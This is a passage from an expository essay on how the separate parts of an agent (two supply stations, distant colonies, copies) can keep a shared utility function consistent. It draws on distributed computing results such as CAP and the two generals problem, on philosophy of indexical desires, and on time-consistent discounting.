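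Physics therefore doesn't determine which order should count, but the stations can choose one by convention. If they aren't moving relative to each other, they can synchronise their clocks and use the times they show. Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* gave a rule that works without synchronised clocks. Each machine numbers its events so that sending a message always gets a lower number than receiving it, and a fixed ranking of the machines breaks ties. But a convention doesn't make messages arrive sooner, so at 12:07 A still can't apply an order that it hasn't heard of.

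### What each remedy costs

The stations could let only A make amendments. Both stations would then apply them in the order A issues them. But B would always be at least ten minutes out of date, and if its crew saw a reason to change the weight, they would have to send A a request and wait twenty minutes for the result. If A stopped transmitting, nobody could amend the weight.

The stations could also change nothing until both agree. If A proposes a new weight at noon, B's consent arrives at 12:20 at the earliest. A can include a starting time in the proposal, such as 12:30, and both stations keep the old weight until then. As long as the messages get through, the stations always use the same weight, but they spend half an hour pursuing an aim that both may already want to change.

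The stations can avoid waiting if they allow only amendments whose order makes no difference. "Double it" and "triple it" turn 2 into 12 in either order. Marc Shapiro and three colleagues developed this idea in their 2011 paper *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*. These are data structures whose copies hold the same value once they have received the same updates, in any order. However, the stations can no longer use "set it to 3", and their copies still differ while an update is on its way.

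A less obvious version allows "set it to 3" again. Each station keeps a list of every amendment with its time of issue, and works out the weight by applying the amendments in time order. The sorted list is the same whichever entry arrives first. When "double it" reaches B at 12:10, B places it before its own order and still gets 3. A also gets 3 at 12:15, but by then it has used a weight of 4 for a quarter of an hour and may have sent off a convoy on that basis. No weight is final until the stations can be sure that no earlier order is still on its way.

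Some proposed amendments should be shared as news instead. If A wants to double the weight because it has seen signs of an epidemic, it can report those signs and leave the utility function unchanged. Suppose both stations care about the number of people who survive, and the value of medicine depends on how many are sick. If one report doubles the odds of an epidemic and a second, independent report triples them, the odds rise sixfold whichever report arrives first. News about the world therefore causes none of the trouble in the table, and only real changes in what the agent wants need the remedies above.

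### Consistency or an answer

At a conference in 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance (the ability to keep working when the network is divided) all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and the result is called the CAP theorem after the initials of the three properties. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that engineers had known about the trade-off since the 1970s and rediscovered it when the web made it commercially important.

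By their definitions, a service is consistent if its answers look as though a single copy had handled every request, one at a time. It is available if every request to a working server eventually gets an answer. It tolerates a divided network if it keeps both properties even when the network loses any number of messages.

The proof carries over easily to the stations. Suppose that while the link is down, A changes the weight from 2 to 4 and confirms the change, and then someone at B asks for the weight. B has received nothing, so it is in the same state as if A had done nothing. It must either answer 2, which is out of date, or wait for the link to recover, which may never happen.

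Clocks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Without them, a server can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch showed that in such a network, a service that always answers can't guarantee consistency even when every message happens to arrive. If the servers have clocks and know the longest possible delay, they can wait for one round trip plus processing time before concluding that a message is missing. For the stations, that is a little over twenty minutes. If nothing has arrived by then, B gives its best guess, so its answer is outdated only when a message has failed. Gilbert and Lynch also define a weaker standard of consistency, which permits outdated answers during an interruption but requires the servers to become consistent again within a fixed time after messages resume.

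The theorem counts a station as available however long it takes to answer, but in practice an answer that comes too late is useless. Even on a perfect link, amending the weight and then reading it must take at least ten minutes in total. Suppose A completes an amendment in three minutes, and B is immediately asked for the weight and answers in five. Only eight minutes have passed since A began, so B can't have heard about the amendment. If the stations are to stay consistent, they can't make both amending and reading fast.

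A third station would help. Gilbert and Lynch review the problem of getting servers to agree on one value, which is harder than keeping a single record up to date. Michael Fischer, Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no method can guarantee agreement if messages have no time limit and even one server might crash. If the network eventually settles down and delivers messages promptly, agreement becomes possible as long as fewer than half the servers crash. A system of two stations can't meet that condition if it loses either one, because one is half of two. With three stations, any two that can reach each other could keep amending the weight while the other waits.

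The stations can make different trade-offs for different preferences. Gilbert and Lynch point out that designers often divide a system into parts that favour consistency and parts that favour availability. The stations could require agreement before changing the weight on human life but let either station adjust the weight on fuel immediately.

The theorem therefore limits how up to date the stations' shared preferences can be while those preferences are changing. Part of this limit may not apply to amendments that can be made in any order. Wikipedia's *CAP theorem* reports that Ken Birman and Roy Friedman restricted a related limit to operations that don't commute, meaning those whose order matters.

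### The two generals

An outdated weight may do little harm if B can correct it later. A lost message matters more when the stations must act together or not at all. Jim Gray formalised this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two divisions of an army on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They start with no plan to attack, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may be captured. General A sends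 the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it.

No number of acknowledgements can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan could, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The plan therefore works with one message fewer, which is a contradiction. The smallest number can't be zero either, because neither general attacks without any messages. So the generals never attack, even though they want exactly the same thing throughout and even on a night when the messenger gets through every time.

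Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of what the generals know about each other's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Eφ means that everyone knows φ, and E²φ means that everyone knows Eφ, then common knowledge of φ is

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on.

The higher levels can matter even when everybody already knows the fact itself. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, a father tells a group of children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then keeps asking whether any of them can prove that theirs is muddy. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, every child can see mud on someone else, so they all already knew what the father told them. But Alice can't see her own forehead, so before the father spoke, she couldn't be sure that Bob knew anyone was muddy. Now she knows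 that if Bob saw no mud, he would conclude that his own forehead was muddy and answer "yes" to the first question. When he doesn't, she realises that he must have seen mud on her. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer "yes" to the second question. If the father had told each child privately, they could never have worked it out.

Alice and Bob need only two levels of knowledge, but the generals need every level. If a plan guarantees a joint attack, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking too. So whenever both attack, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Each message that arrives adds at most one level.

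Halpern and Moses prove a more general result. If any message might fail, and a sender who hears nothing back can't rule out that none of its messages arrived, then communication can't create any common knowledge that wouldn't have existed at that time without it. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the consequence for the generals in economic terms, saying that no one can design a mechanism that guarantees a coordinated attack.

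This rules out common knowledge of an amendment that A sends B over an unreliable link, but not of the original utility function. Halpern and Moses allow for information built into the processors from the start, and the stations' builders can give both stations the same function along with the fact that the other has it. A shared clock can also make the time common knowledge without any messages.

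Even reliable delivery isn't quite enough to create common knowledge, because a new fact has to become common knowledge for everyone at the same instant, and Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems can't guarantee perfectly simultaneous events. They identify weaker forms of common knowledge that such systems can often achieve, including forms suited to actions that everyone performs eventually or within a fixed interval. The fixed-interval form is enough for two stations that need to adopt a new weight within the same hour.

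The generals' problem also depends on their refusal to take any risk. Suppose each message has an independent one in a hundred chance of failing. General A could send the order ten times and then attack without waiting for a reply. The chance that none of the ten arrives is 1 in 10^20. An agent that maximises expected utility would normally accept that risk if the stakes are finite.

### The electronic mail game

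Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 paper *The Electronic Mail Game* shows that lost messages can also keep people from acting even when they are willing to take risks. In a version for the stations, a ship is in distress a quarter of the time, and only A can see it. When a ship is in distress, A's computer automatically sends B a message. The two computers then acknowledge each other's messages in turn until one is lost, and each message has a one in a hundred chance of being lost. Each crew sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. If both crews launch for a ship in distress, each gets 10. A crew that launches alone, or when no ship needs help, loses 20. A crew that holds back gets 0.

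If A sees no distress, it holds back. If B receives no message, there is almost certainly no ship in distress, so B holds back too. If A has sent one message and received no reply, either the message failed or it arrived and the reply failed. The chance that the message itself failed is 1/1.99, slightly more than half, and in that case B holds back. Even if B would launch in the other case, launching is worth at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20 = −5.1 to A, so A holds back. The same reasoning leads B to hold back when it has received one message and no answer to its acknowledgement, and it applies again after every later message. Even after fifty messages have got through, when both crews know about the ship and each knows a great deal about what the other knows, neither launches.

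Both crews want the rescue, but they don't share a utility function, because a crew that launches alone bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that they share one that assigns 10 to a rescue, −20 to any other launch and 0 to both holding back. Suppose also that A launches whenever it sees a ship in distress, and B launches whenever it receives a message. When there is a ship in distress, the expected utility of this policy is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7.

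The argument that stopped the crews doesn't undermine this policy. If A receives no reply, launching is still worth about −5.1, but holding back is now worth about −9.9, because B may have received the message and launched alone, and A cares about that loss as much as B does. So A launches. Never launching is also stable, since neither station gains by launching alone. The stations therefore still have to agree on the better policy beforehand. In this version, at least, uncertain messages prevent the stations from acting only when their interests differ or they have chosen a poor policy.

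### Values between the stars

Signals between stars take years, and a distant colony might wait millennia for an answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that the colony's values could still stay the same. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, and would let institutions pursue those values competently for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

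Storing the specification looks like the easy part. A rough calculation from forum discussion of their argument assumes that each bit in computer memory has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of error per day. If a computer stores every bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value each day, a bit is lost only when at least three copies fail on the same day. For a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10^15 bits, the chance of a single error in a billion years is then about one in 10,000. Keeping five such stores in different places protects against larger accidents. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed on any given day, and its owners replace it within a day, the chance that at least one always survives over the same billion years is 99.96 per cent. The scheme takes 25 times the original storage, and the calculation assumes that failures are independent and that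 somebody is always there to replace the hardware.

However, an agent's values may not be stored in a separate file. People seem to hold theirs in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which new experiences can change. Two identical copies of a person could therefore come to want different things after a few years on different planets.

One proposal for holding a scattered civilisation together is for the travellers and the people at home to exchange simulations of their leaders before a colony ship leaves. Each side can then consult the simulations instead of waiting for a reply. But the simulations become less accurate as the originals change. The two sides can prevent this by freezing the leaders' values, or limit it by periodically exchanging new simulations. Freezing works at any distance, but it blocks changes that the civilisation might later welcome. Exchanging new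 simulations allows those changes but requires the colonies to stay within reach. A compromise is to freeze a constitution and let everything else vary within it. Whatever the colonies choose, similar decision-makers have similar weaknesses, so an internal failure that destroys one colony might destroy the others.

A participant in the discussion estimated that if a civilisation spreads at close to the speed of light, the expansion of the universe will prevent its home galaxy from ever hearing back from about seven-eighths of the galaxies it colonises. Let R be the furthest distance that a ship leaving now could ever reach, measured in a way that factors out the expansion. A colony at distance d can report its arrival only if the outward and return trips fit within R, so d can be at most R/2, which encloses one-eighth of the volume. Home's reply can reach only 1/27 of the colonies, and home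 can hear back again from only 1/64. For the rest, anything home wants the colonists to value has to travel with them or follow soon after. These estimates assume that current cosmology is correct.

Critics questioned whether anyone should want to bind distant descendants at all. Suppose our ancestors had believed that society would collapse without human sacrifices to a rain god, and had made the practice permanent. The critics thought it would be better to leave descendants a full record of our reasoning so that they can judge it. One reply was that these ancestors had made a factual mistake. If they had fixed the survival of society as their goal, people could have dropped the sacrifices once they learned more about rain. That reply works only if the ancestors wanted sacrifice as a means to that goal. Another critic objected that fixing values prevents improvement as much as decay. The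 reply was that anyone who can specify the difference can write it into the utility function, but nobody in the exchange specified it.

Colonies can also fail to act in line with one another when their shared goal is perfectly preserved. Suppose every colony permanently aims to create as much pleasure as possible, and one is convinced by an argument that a certain design would produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in the colony's reasoning, and the design produces something else, even though the colony's stored goal still matches everyone else's. Choosing one design in advance might not help, because that design could be flawed too. A civilisation run by AI systems could instead give none of them any work resembling ethics or philosophy, but the participant who described this option called it a bad idea.

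## What changes when a preference refers to "me", "here" or "now"?

When their program told stations A and B to maximise supplies "here", the same words gave them different goals, because "here" referred to a different place for each station. The obvious remedy is to rewrite the goal without the indexical. Philosophers have debated since the 1960s whether such rewriting always works, starting with beliefs.

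### The messy shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess".

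If we describe this new belief without "I", as "John Perry is making a mess", it doesn't explain why he stopped, because he would have stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Replacing his name with a longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in this shop", has the same problem. The belief could also then be false even though he was right about the mess, for example if he had forgotten that he'd shaved. Perry calls an indexical essential when the belief no longer explains the action once the indexical is replaced.

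"Now" can also be essential to explaining why someone acts. A professor wants to attend a meeting that he knows starts at noon. He sits in his office until noon, then gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. But his desire to be at the meeting at noon contains no indexical and stays the same all morning. Perry's argument is therefore compatible with an agent whose parts all share a non-indexical goal, as long as each part can tell where and when it is. In the rescue where only A should launch, the program had to read which station it was on, but both stations could have the same rescue as their goal.

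Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that some desires are indexical too. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about the world, Lewis concludes that they lack a different kind of knowledge, which he calls *de se* because it concerns oneself as oneself. The gods also want no world other than their own. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would gain a desire without wanting the world to be any different.

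Lewis gives a more familiar example from his own diary. He knows that he will finish his graduate admissions work on Wednesday, and that he will then sit by the fire and be glad it's over. His earlier selves know the same dates but aren't glad. The Wednesday self is pleased to be located after the work.

### Worlds with a marked inhabitant

Lewis describes such attitudes by adapting an idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A cat chased by a dog wants to be on a roof. Suppose a possible world contains two very similar cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. We can't tell whether the cat wants this world until we know which of the two it would be. A centred world includes this information because it is a possible world with an individual and a time marked. The cat wants the centred worlds in which the marked cat is on a roof, and fears those in which the marked cat is in the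 dog's jaws.

Lewis thinks decision theory needs very little change to handle such preferences. Probabilities and utilities now apply to centred worlds, and everything else works as before. Take Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac invented by Perry, who knows that he is lost in either the Stanford library or Harvard's Widener library. To get out, he must go down if he is at Stanford and up if he is at Widener. He has learned from the books there that each library has one lost amnesiac in it. Each of the two men may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man, which makes eight possibilities. If both go down, the man at Stanford escapes and the man at Widener doesn't. These two outcomes occur in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, but Lingens has to distinguish them to decide what to do.

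### Are indexicals really essential?

Stokke separates two claims that people draw from these cases. One is that nobody can act intentionally without de se thoughts. The other is that de se thoughts require a new theory of what beliefs and desires are about. A sceptic can reject either claim and accept the other.

Ruth Millikan, an early sceptic, argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that agents must take account of their relation to the world in order to act, but that this generally isn't the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. For instance, a station that aims a rocket needs to know its distance and direction from the ship, and knowing what "here" refers to gives it neither.

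*The Inessential Indexical* (Cappelen and Dever 2013) and *The Myth of the De Se* (Magidor 2015) suggest that the shopper illustrates a more general point, that we can't freely exchange two terms for the same thing when we explain an action. Suppose station A wants to save North Depot and hears that Depot 7 is on fire. These are the same depot, but A doesn't know that and sends no help. If we replace "North Depot" with "Depot 7" in describing what A wants, we can no longer explain why A sends no help, even though neither name is an indexical. Morgan (2023) illustrates this sceptical view of indexicals with the category of mammals native to Wyoming or France, whose members share important features, but only those that all mammals share.

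Perry's original argument contains a reply. We can repair the explanation about the depot by adding the belief "Depot 7 is North Depot", which has no indexical. To repair the explanation about the shopper, we have to add "I am John Perry", which reintroduces the indexical "I". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant.

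But a part may not need that extra belief if its construction serves the same purpose. Teller's *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical* describes robots of different colours on a grid surrounded by mirrors. A message board displays instructions such as "Red robot: move to B5". Each robot has a register containing the name of its own colour, and it carries out an instruction only if the two names match. Without the register, a robot can instead read an instruction, stamp its feet and look in the mirrors to see which colour of robot is stamping. It obeys if that is the colour in the instruction. The same method lets the red robot respond correctly to the report "the red robot is making a mess by trailing sugar". Every stored sentence is in the third person, and the wiring between a robot's camera, processor and feet connects the sentence to the right robot.

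Teller concludes that cases like the messy shopper don't by themselves prove that action requires indexicals. He answers the objection that robots don't really act by saying that a properly designed robot acts on its designer's behalf, so some real actions don't use indexicals. Someone might still object that the register is an "I" under another name. But whatever we call the register, a non-indexical goal and a file containing the station's name are enough for each station to do its own part.

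Magidor mainly disputes Lewis's claim that de se attitudes require us to move from possible worlds to centred worlds. Lewis grants that sets of possible worlds can't distinguish the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 from the belief that 123 + 456 = 579, since both are true in every world. The possible-worlds account therefore needs repair for reasons unrelated to indexicals, and the same repair might also handle Lewis's example of the two gods. But Lewis doesn't claim that his theory is the only workable one, and centred worlds can be a convenient way to keep track of what each part wants even if we don't have to use them.

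### One utility function, several rankings

Let u(w, c) be the utility of world w for the individual and time marked by the centre c. Every part of an agent can store an identical copy of u, but each part evaluates worlds from its own centre. Holding c fixed turns u into an ordinary utility function over uncentred worlds, and a different c can give a different ranking of those worlds.

Suppose a depot has one shipment. The program gives the shipment a utility of 10 if it arrives here today, 4 if it arrives here on another day, and 0 if it goes to the other station.

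| Where the shipment goes | Utility for A on Monday | Utility for A on Tuesday | Utility for B on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A on Monday | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| To A on Tuesday | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| To B on Monday | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Station A's preferences on Monday conflict with B's because they refer to "here", and with its own preferences on Tuesday because they refer to "today". These conflicts arise even though nobody has altered the program and neither station is mistaken about where the crates will go.

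Not every indexical utility function has this effect. The parts have coherent preferences when some function v over uncentred worlds satisfies

u(w, c) = a_c · v(w) + b_c

for every centre c, where a_c is a positive number and b_c is any number. These two numbers may differ from part to part, because utility has no natural zero or unit. No v can fit the table, since its columns rank the shipments differently. But suppose that each station counts every crate equally, wherever it arrives, and adds 5 if it is station A. This is an indexical preference, like a god's wish to be the one on the tallest mountain. It still causes no disagreement about crates, because the extra 5 is the same wherever they go.

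### A station that doesn't know its own name

So far each station has known where it is. Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, asks how indexical and non-indexical utilities are related when a person isn't sure of the time. Suppose someone always values receiving $100 in a week at 10 and receiving it in six days at 11. On 1 November, she values receiving $100 on 8 November at 10. On 2 November, she values it at 11, even though her indexical utilities haven't changed. If she thinks today is equally likely to be either date, Spohn sets the utility of that $100 at the average, 10.5.

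In general, let u be her indexical utility, v her non-indexical utility and p her probabilities. For a good X on date t,

v(X on date t) = Σ_τ p(date t is τ days from now) · u(X in τ days).

The non-indexical utility is the average of the indexical utilities, weighted by the probability the agent gives each date. If she is certain of the date, that date has probability 1, so the two kinds of utility agree.

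Spohn deals only with time, but the same reasoning extends to place. A station restarts after a power cut and can't tell whether it is A or B. For a shipment X,

v(X at A) = p(I am A) · u(X here) + p(I am B) · u(X at the other station).

Suppose ten crates are worth 10 to the agent if they arrive here and 2 if they arrive at the other station. If the agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it is A, ten crates at A are worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and ten crates at B are worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4.

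| Chance that it is station A | Value of ten crates at A | Value of ten crates at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 |

If both stations restart at once with the same evidence, they have the same probabilities and therefore value every shipment alike. With even odds, neither cares where the crates go. Then each finds its nameplate, and the top row of the table now applies to one station and the bottom row to the other. This true and relevant information makes their preferences diverge, whereas sharing information would have brought them into agreement about the solar storm.

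Spohn derives the formula from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. He also needs two assumptions, which in the station example are that being A rather than B has no value in itself, and that the news that crates are going to A doesn't change how confident a station is that it is A. The station that liked being A violates the first assumption, and a station that knows depots usually announce shipments only to the recipient would violate the second.

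This formula can't generally hold together with its reverse, which may seem equally natural and treats the value of crates "here" as the expectation of the non-indexical values. At a 0.7 chance of being A, the reversed formula makes ten crates here worth 0.7 × 7.6 + 0.3 × 4.4 = 6.64, but we assumed they were worth 10. We therefore have to decide which utilities to start from, and Spohn thinks this depends on the case. A tax return has to arrive by a fixed date, whereas someone who needs medicine wants to have it from now on, whatever the date is. For time preference, he starts from the indexical utilities and uses the original formula to argue for exponential discounting, in which each further day of delay reduces a good's value by the same proportion.

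### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Two copies of the same agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are units of supplies.

| Choices | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only copy 1 defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only copy 2 defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If each copy counts only what "I" get, defecting is better for it whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If both count the total instead, there is no dilemma, because cooperating is better whatever the other does. The total is 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other defects.

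Strictly speaking, the copies have replaced the dilemma with a different game rather than solved it. This works only if the payoffs are supplies. Utilities would already reflect everything each copy cares about, including the other copy, so there would be nothing left to add. Whether selfish copies would rewrite their preferences to count the total is a separate question.

A copy can cooperate without caring about the other as much as itself. Suppose each counts its own payoff plus k times the other's. When the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3k and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if k is above 2/3. When the other defects, cooperating is worth 5k and defecting is worth 1 + k, so cooperating is better if k is above 1/4. Copies with k = 0.8 will therefore cooperate whatever they expect of each other. They still don't have coherent preferences, because each would rather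 be the one with 5 than the one with 0. They therefore pass the plan test for an agent's parts but fail the ranking test.

Cooperation isn't always the better choice for copies that care about the total payoff, either. If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, the total is highest when exactly one copy defects. The copies then agree about the outcomes but need a way to decide which one defects, just as the stations needed different jobs when each launch was expensive.

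Hiding the copies' names from them helps less than one might expect from the example of the restarted stations. A selfish copy that thinks it is equally likely to be copy 1 or copy 2 values "copy 1 gets 5 and copy 2 gets nothing" at 2.5, so if an outsider asked both copies to choose between that outcome and 3 each, both would choose 3 each. But when a copy picks its own move, defecting gives it more whichever copy it is. It will still defect unless it reasons that its choice also determines the other copy's choice.

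### When a probability is a share of copies

Calculations like the one for the restarted station treat "I might be A or B" like "there might or might not be a storm". Wei Dai has questioned whether this is legitimate, because independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixing the same third possibility into two options, may not apply to both. Independence makes sense when the probability is about which possible world is actual, since what happens in the other worlds shouldn't affect what we prefer in the actual one. But if the probability is a share of copies, all of the copies exist, so what happens to one may affect another or change how much we value what happens to the other.

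In his example, somebody copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B does the same with vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Exactly one vaccine works, with equal odds for each, and you want at least one of you to receive it. Since you both reason alike, you press the same button. If you press A or B, there is a 1/2 chance that anyone is protected, while pressing C guarantees that one of you is.

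Button C is clearly the best button, but independence implies that it is no better than A or B. From inside the room, C looks like a gamble that gives you vaccine A or vaccine B with equal probability, and you have no reason to prefer one vaccine to the other. By independence, an even mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either alone.

Some critics replied that being in a different room is a different state of the world, so you can work out the utility of each button in each state and take the average. This doesn't work here because "I get vaccine A" has no fixed utility, since it is worth more if the other person gets B. Another critic turned the puzzle into a game between two strangers in separate rooms, who win $100 each if they press buttons for different numbers. Their buttons are "1", "2" and "my room number". Both should obviously press the third, and game theory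 can easily explain why. Wei Dai answered that the explanation never uses the probability of being in one room or the other, which adds to the doubt about what such a probability means.

A better reply is to list every combination of what the two people do. With three buttons each, there are nine combinations, and the agent can assign a utility to each. "The original gets A and the copy gets B" is then one whole outcome, not an even gamble between two. A list of six possibilities, three for the original and three for the copy, can't express a preference for the two to receive different vaccines, although it gives a clear meaning to "the probability of being the original". Independence still applies to gambles over whole outcomes, such as a coin toss that decides which buttons work, but a share of copies can't be treated as an ordinary probability. Marschak and Radner's teams avoid this problem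 because their probabilities cover only the state of the world and their utilities depend on everyone's actions together.

Shares of copies can still serve as probabilities when the value of an outcome is a sum with one term for each copy. Button A protects two people or none, and button C always protects one. Both protect one person on average, so if you want to maximise the expected number of people protected, the buttons are equally good and there is no longer any conflict with independence. This also explains why dividing the credit helped the ten people who had to answer "yea" or "nay". The charity's $1,000 was a single donation, and giving each of the nine deciders a ninth of the credit turned its value into a sum with one term for each decider.

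One participant in the discussion went further and suggested that independence is only an approximation even for ordinary probabilities. If agents can work out what they would do in other possible situations, they might coordinate across those situations even though only one is actual. This would threaten the standard theory far more seriously than the vaccine case does, but the argument depends on a contested view of what one choice can determine.

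### The most comfortable chair

Some preferences seem to depend on who does the choosing. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host gave him the most comfortable chair, but who won't take it himself. Sen concluded that a preference should specify who is choosing, so that the guest has one ranking of outcomes for when he chooses and another for when the host does.

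Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, uses Lewis's theory to give the guest a single ranking again by including more in the outcomes he ranks. Some of these additions can be described without indexicals. "Sen takes the chair" and "the host gives Sen the chair" are different courses of events, so the guest can value them differently even though he ends up in the chair in both. Any concern for the guests who get worse chairs can also be described without indexicals, though Sen said that he didn't have such concern in mind.

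Ferrante thinks something is still missing. If Sen says "I take the most comfortable chair", he describes the same event as "the 1998 Nobel prize winner in economics takes the most comfortable chair", because he won that prize. But he may be glad for the prize winner to have a good seat, whoever that is, and still be embarrassed to take it himself. On Ferrante's account, Sen dislikes having the property of being the person who takes the best chair. Lewis's centred worlds can represent this dislike because they specify which guest Sen is.

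The difference between these two additions matters a great deal for an agent with parts. Suppose stations A and B both prefer that no station order the last crate for itself. That preference concerns how the crate came to be where it is, so A and B can share it. If each instead prefers that "I" not order the last crate for myself, A would rather B do it and B would rather A do it, so they rank the same two outcomes in opposite ways even though they have the same scruple.

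With enough detail added to the outcomes, any pattern of choices can look consistent. Ferrante recognizes this risk and objects to redescribing the options after a choice has caused trouble. He recommends deciding in advance what sorts of things people have preferences about, and he chooses properties as Lewis understands them. But Lewis counts any set of possible beings as a property, including sets that nobody would ordinarily group together. Such a theory can easily accommodate the guest's embarrassment and almost any other reason he might give for leaving the chair empty.

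## Which ways of favouring the near keep every part in agreement?

Few agents care only about what happens here or now. Station A might count a crate at station B as nine-tenths of a crate of its own, and most people care somewhat about next month's dinners, though less than about tonight's. We can describe such an agent by the weights its parts give to different places or times. Let i be a part's standpoint, meaning its own place or time, and let j run over the places or times at which goods can arrive. The part values an outcome at

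V_i = Σ_j w_i(j) · u_j(x_j),

where x_j is what arrives at j, u_j measures how good it is there, and w_i(j) is the weight that a part at i gives to j. All the parts share the functions u_j, so they can differ only in their weights.

### Proportional weights

Under this formula, the parts rank all outcomes alike exactly when each part's weights are a positive multiple of every other part's. Such weights guarantee agreement because multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks outcomes.

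If two parts' weights aren't proportional, they will disagree about some choice, as long as goods come in small enough amounts. Suppose A gives crates at North Depot a weight of 2 and crates at South Depot a weight of 1, while B gives them weights of 3 and 2. One northern crate is worth two southern ones to A but only one and a half to B. Given a choice between four northern crates and seven southern ones, A prefers the north (8 against 7) and B prefers the south (14 against 12), because the offer falls between their exchange rates. If B's weights were 4 and 2, its exchange rate would match A's and no such offer could make them disagree.

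### Carrying one discount function forward

A discount function sets how much less a good counts the further it lies from the part that evaluates it. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, points out that a future date's weight can depend on how far off it is or on the date itself. He may care about drinking champagne next 26 September, for example, because it is his birthday. The weight changes as the day approaches if it depends on distance, but stays the same if it depends only on the birthday.

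Suppose that only distance matters and that a person uses the same discount function d every day, so that w_i(j) = d(j − i). Each day's self considers only the goods still to come. On day 0, the goods due on days n and n + 1 have weights d(n) and d(n + 1). A day later they are both one day closer, so their weights are d(n − 1) and d(n). For these pairs to be proportional, we need

d(n + 1) / d(n) = d(n) / d(n − 1).

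Every extra day of delay must therefore multiply a good's weight by the same factor. If we call the factor δ and give present goods a weight of 1, a good n days away has weight d(n) = δⁿ, which is exponential discounting. Strotz derived it for continuous time and called it the harmony case. In 1956, a person who discounts this way weighs 1957 against 1958 just as he will in 1957, so he has no reason to revise his plan when 1957 comes.

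Consistency determines the shape of the discount function but not its steepness. A factor of 0.5 a day is as consistent as a factor of 0.99. So is a factor of 1, which means no discounting, or a factor above 1, which favours the distant future.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let an agent use a new list of weights at each age. They proved that the agent never changes its plans, whatever environment it faces, if and only if each later list is a multiple of the first for all the dates still ahead. Many patterns that aren't exponential meet this condition. For example, a station due to close on day 30 might give every day through day 30 a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0. Its day-1 self looks twenty-nine days ahead and its day-20 self only ten, but they never disagree about a delivery that is still in the future for both.

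A horizon that moves with the agent, by contrast, can make it abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent can take a single reward of 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow, 3/4 the day after, and so on. It gives today and tomorrow equal weight and ignores everything later. Today it decides to wait for the 2/3. Tomorrow the 3/4 is a day away, so it decides to wait again. It waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts by 0.9 a day values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58, so it plans to take the third and keeps to that plan.

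### The hyperbolic reversal

A simple kind of hyperbolic discounting divides a good's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose a station can have 100 units of supplies on day 10 or 120 on day 11.

| Value seen from | 100 units on day 10 | 120 units on day 11 |
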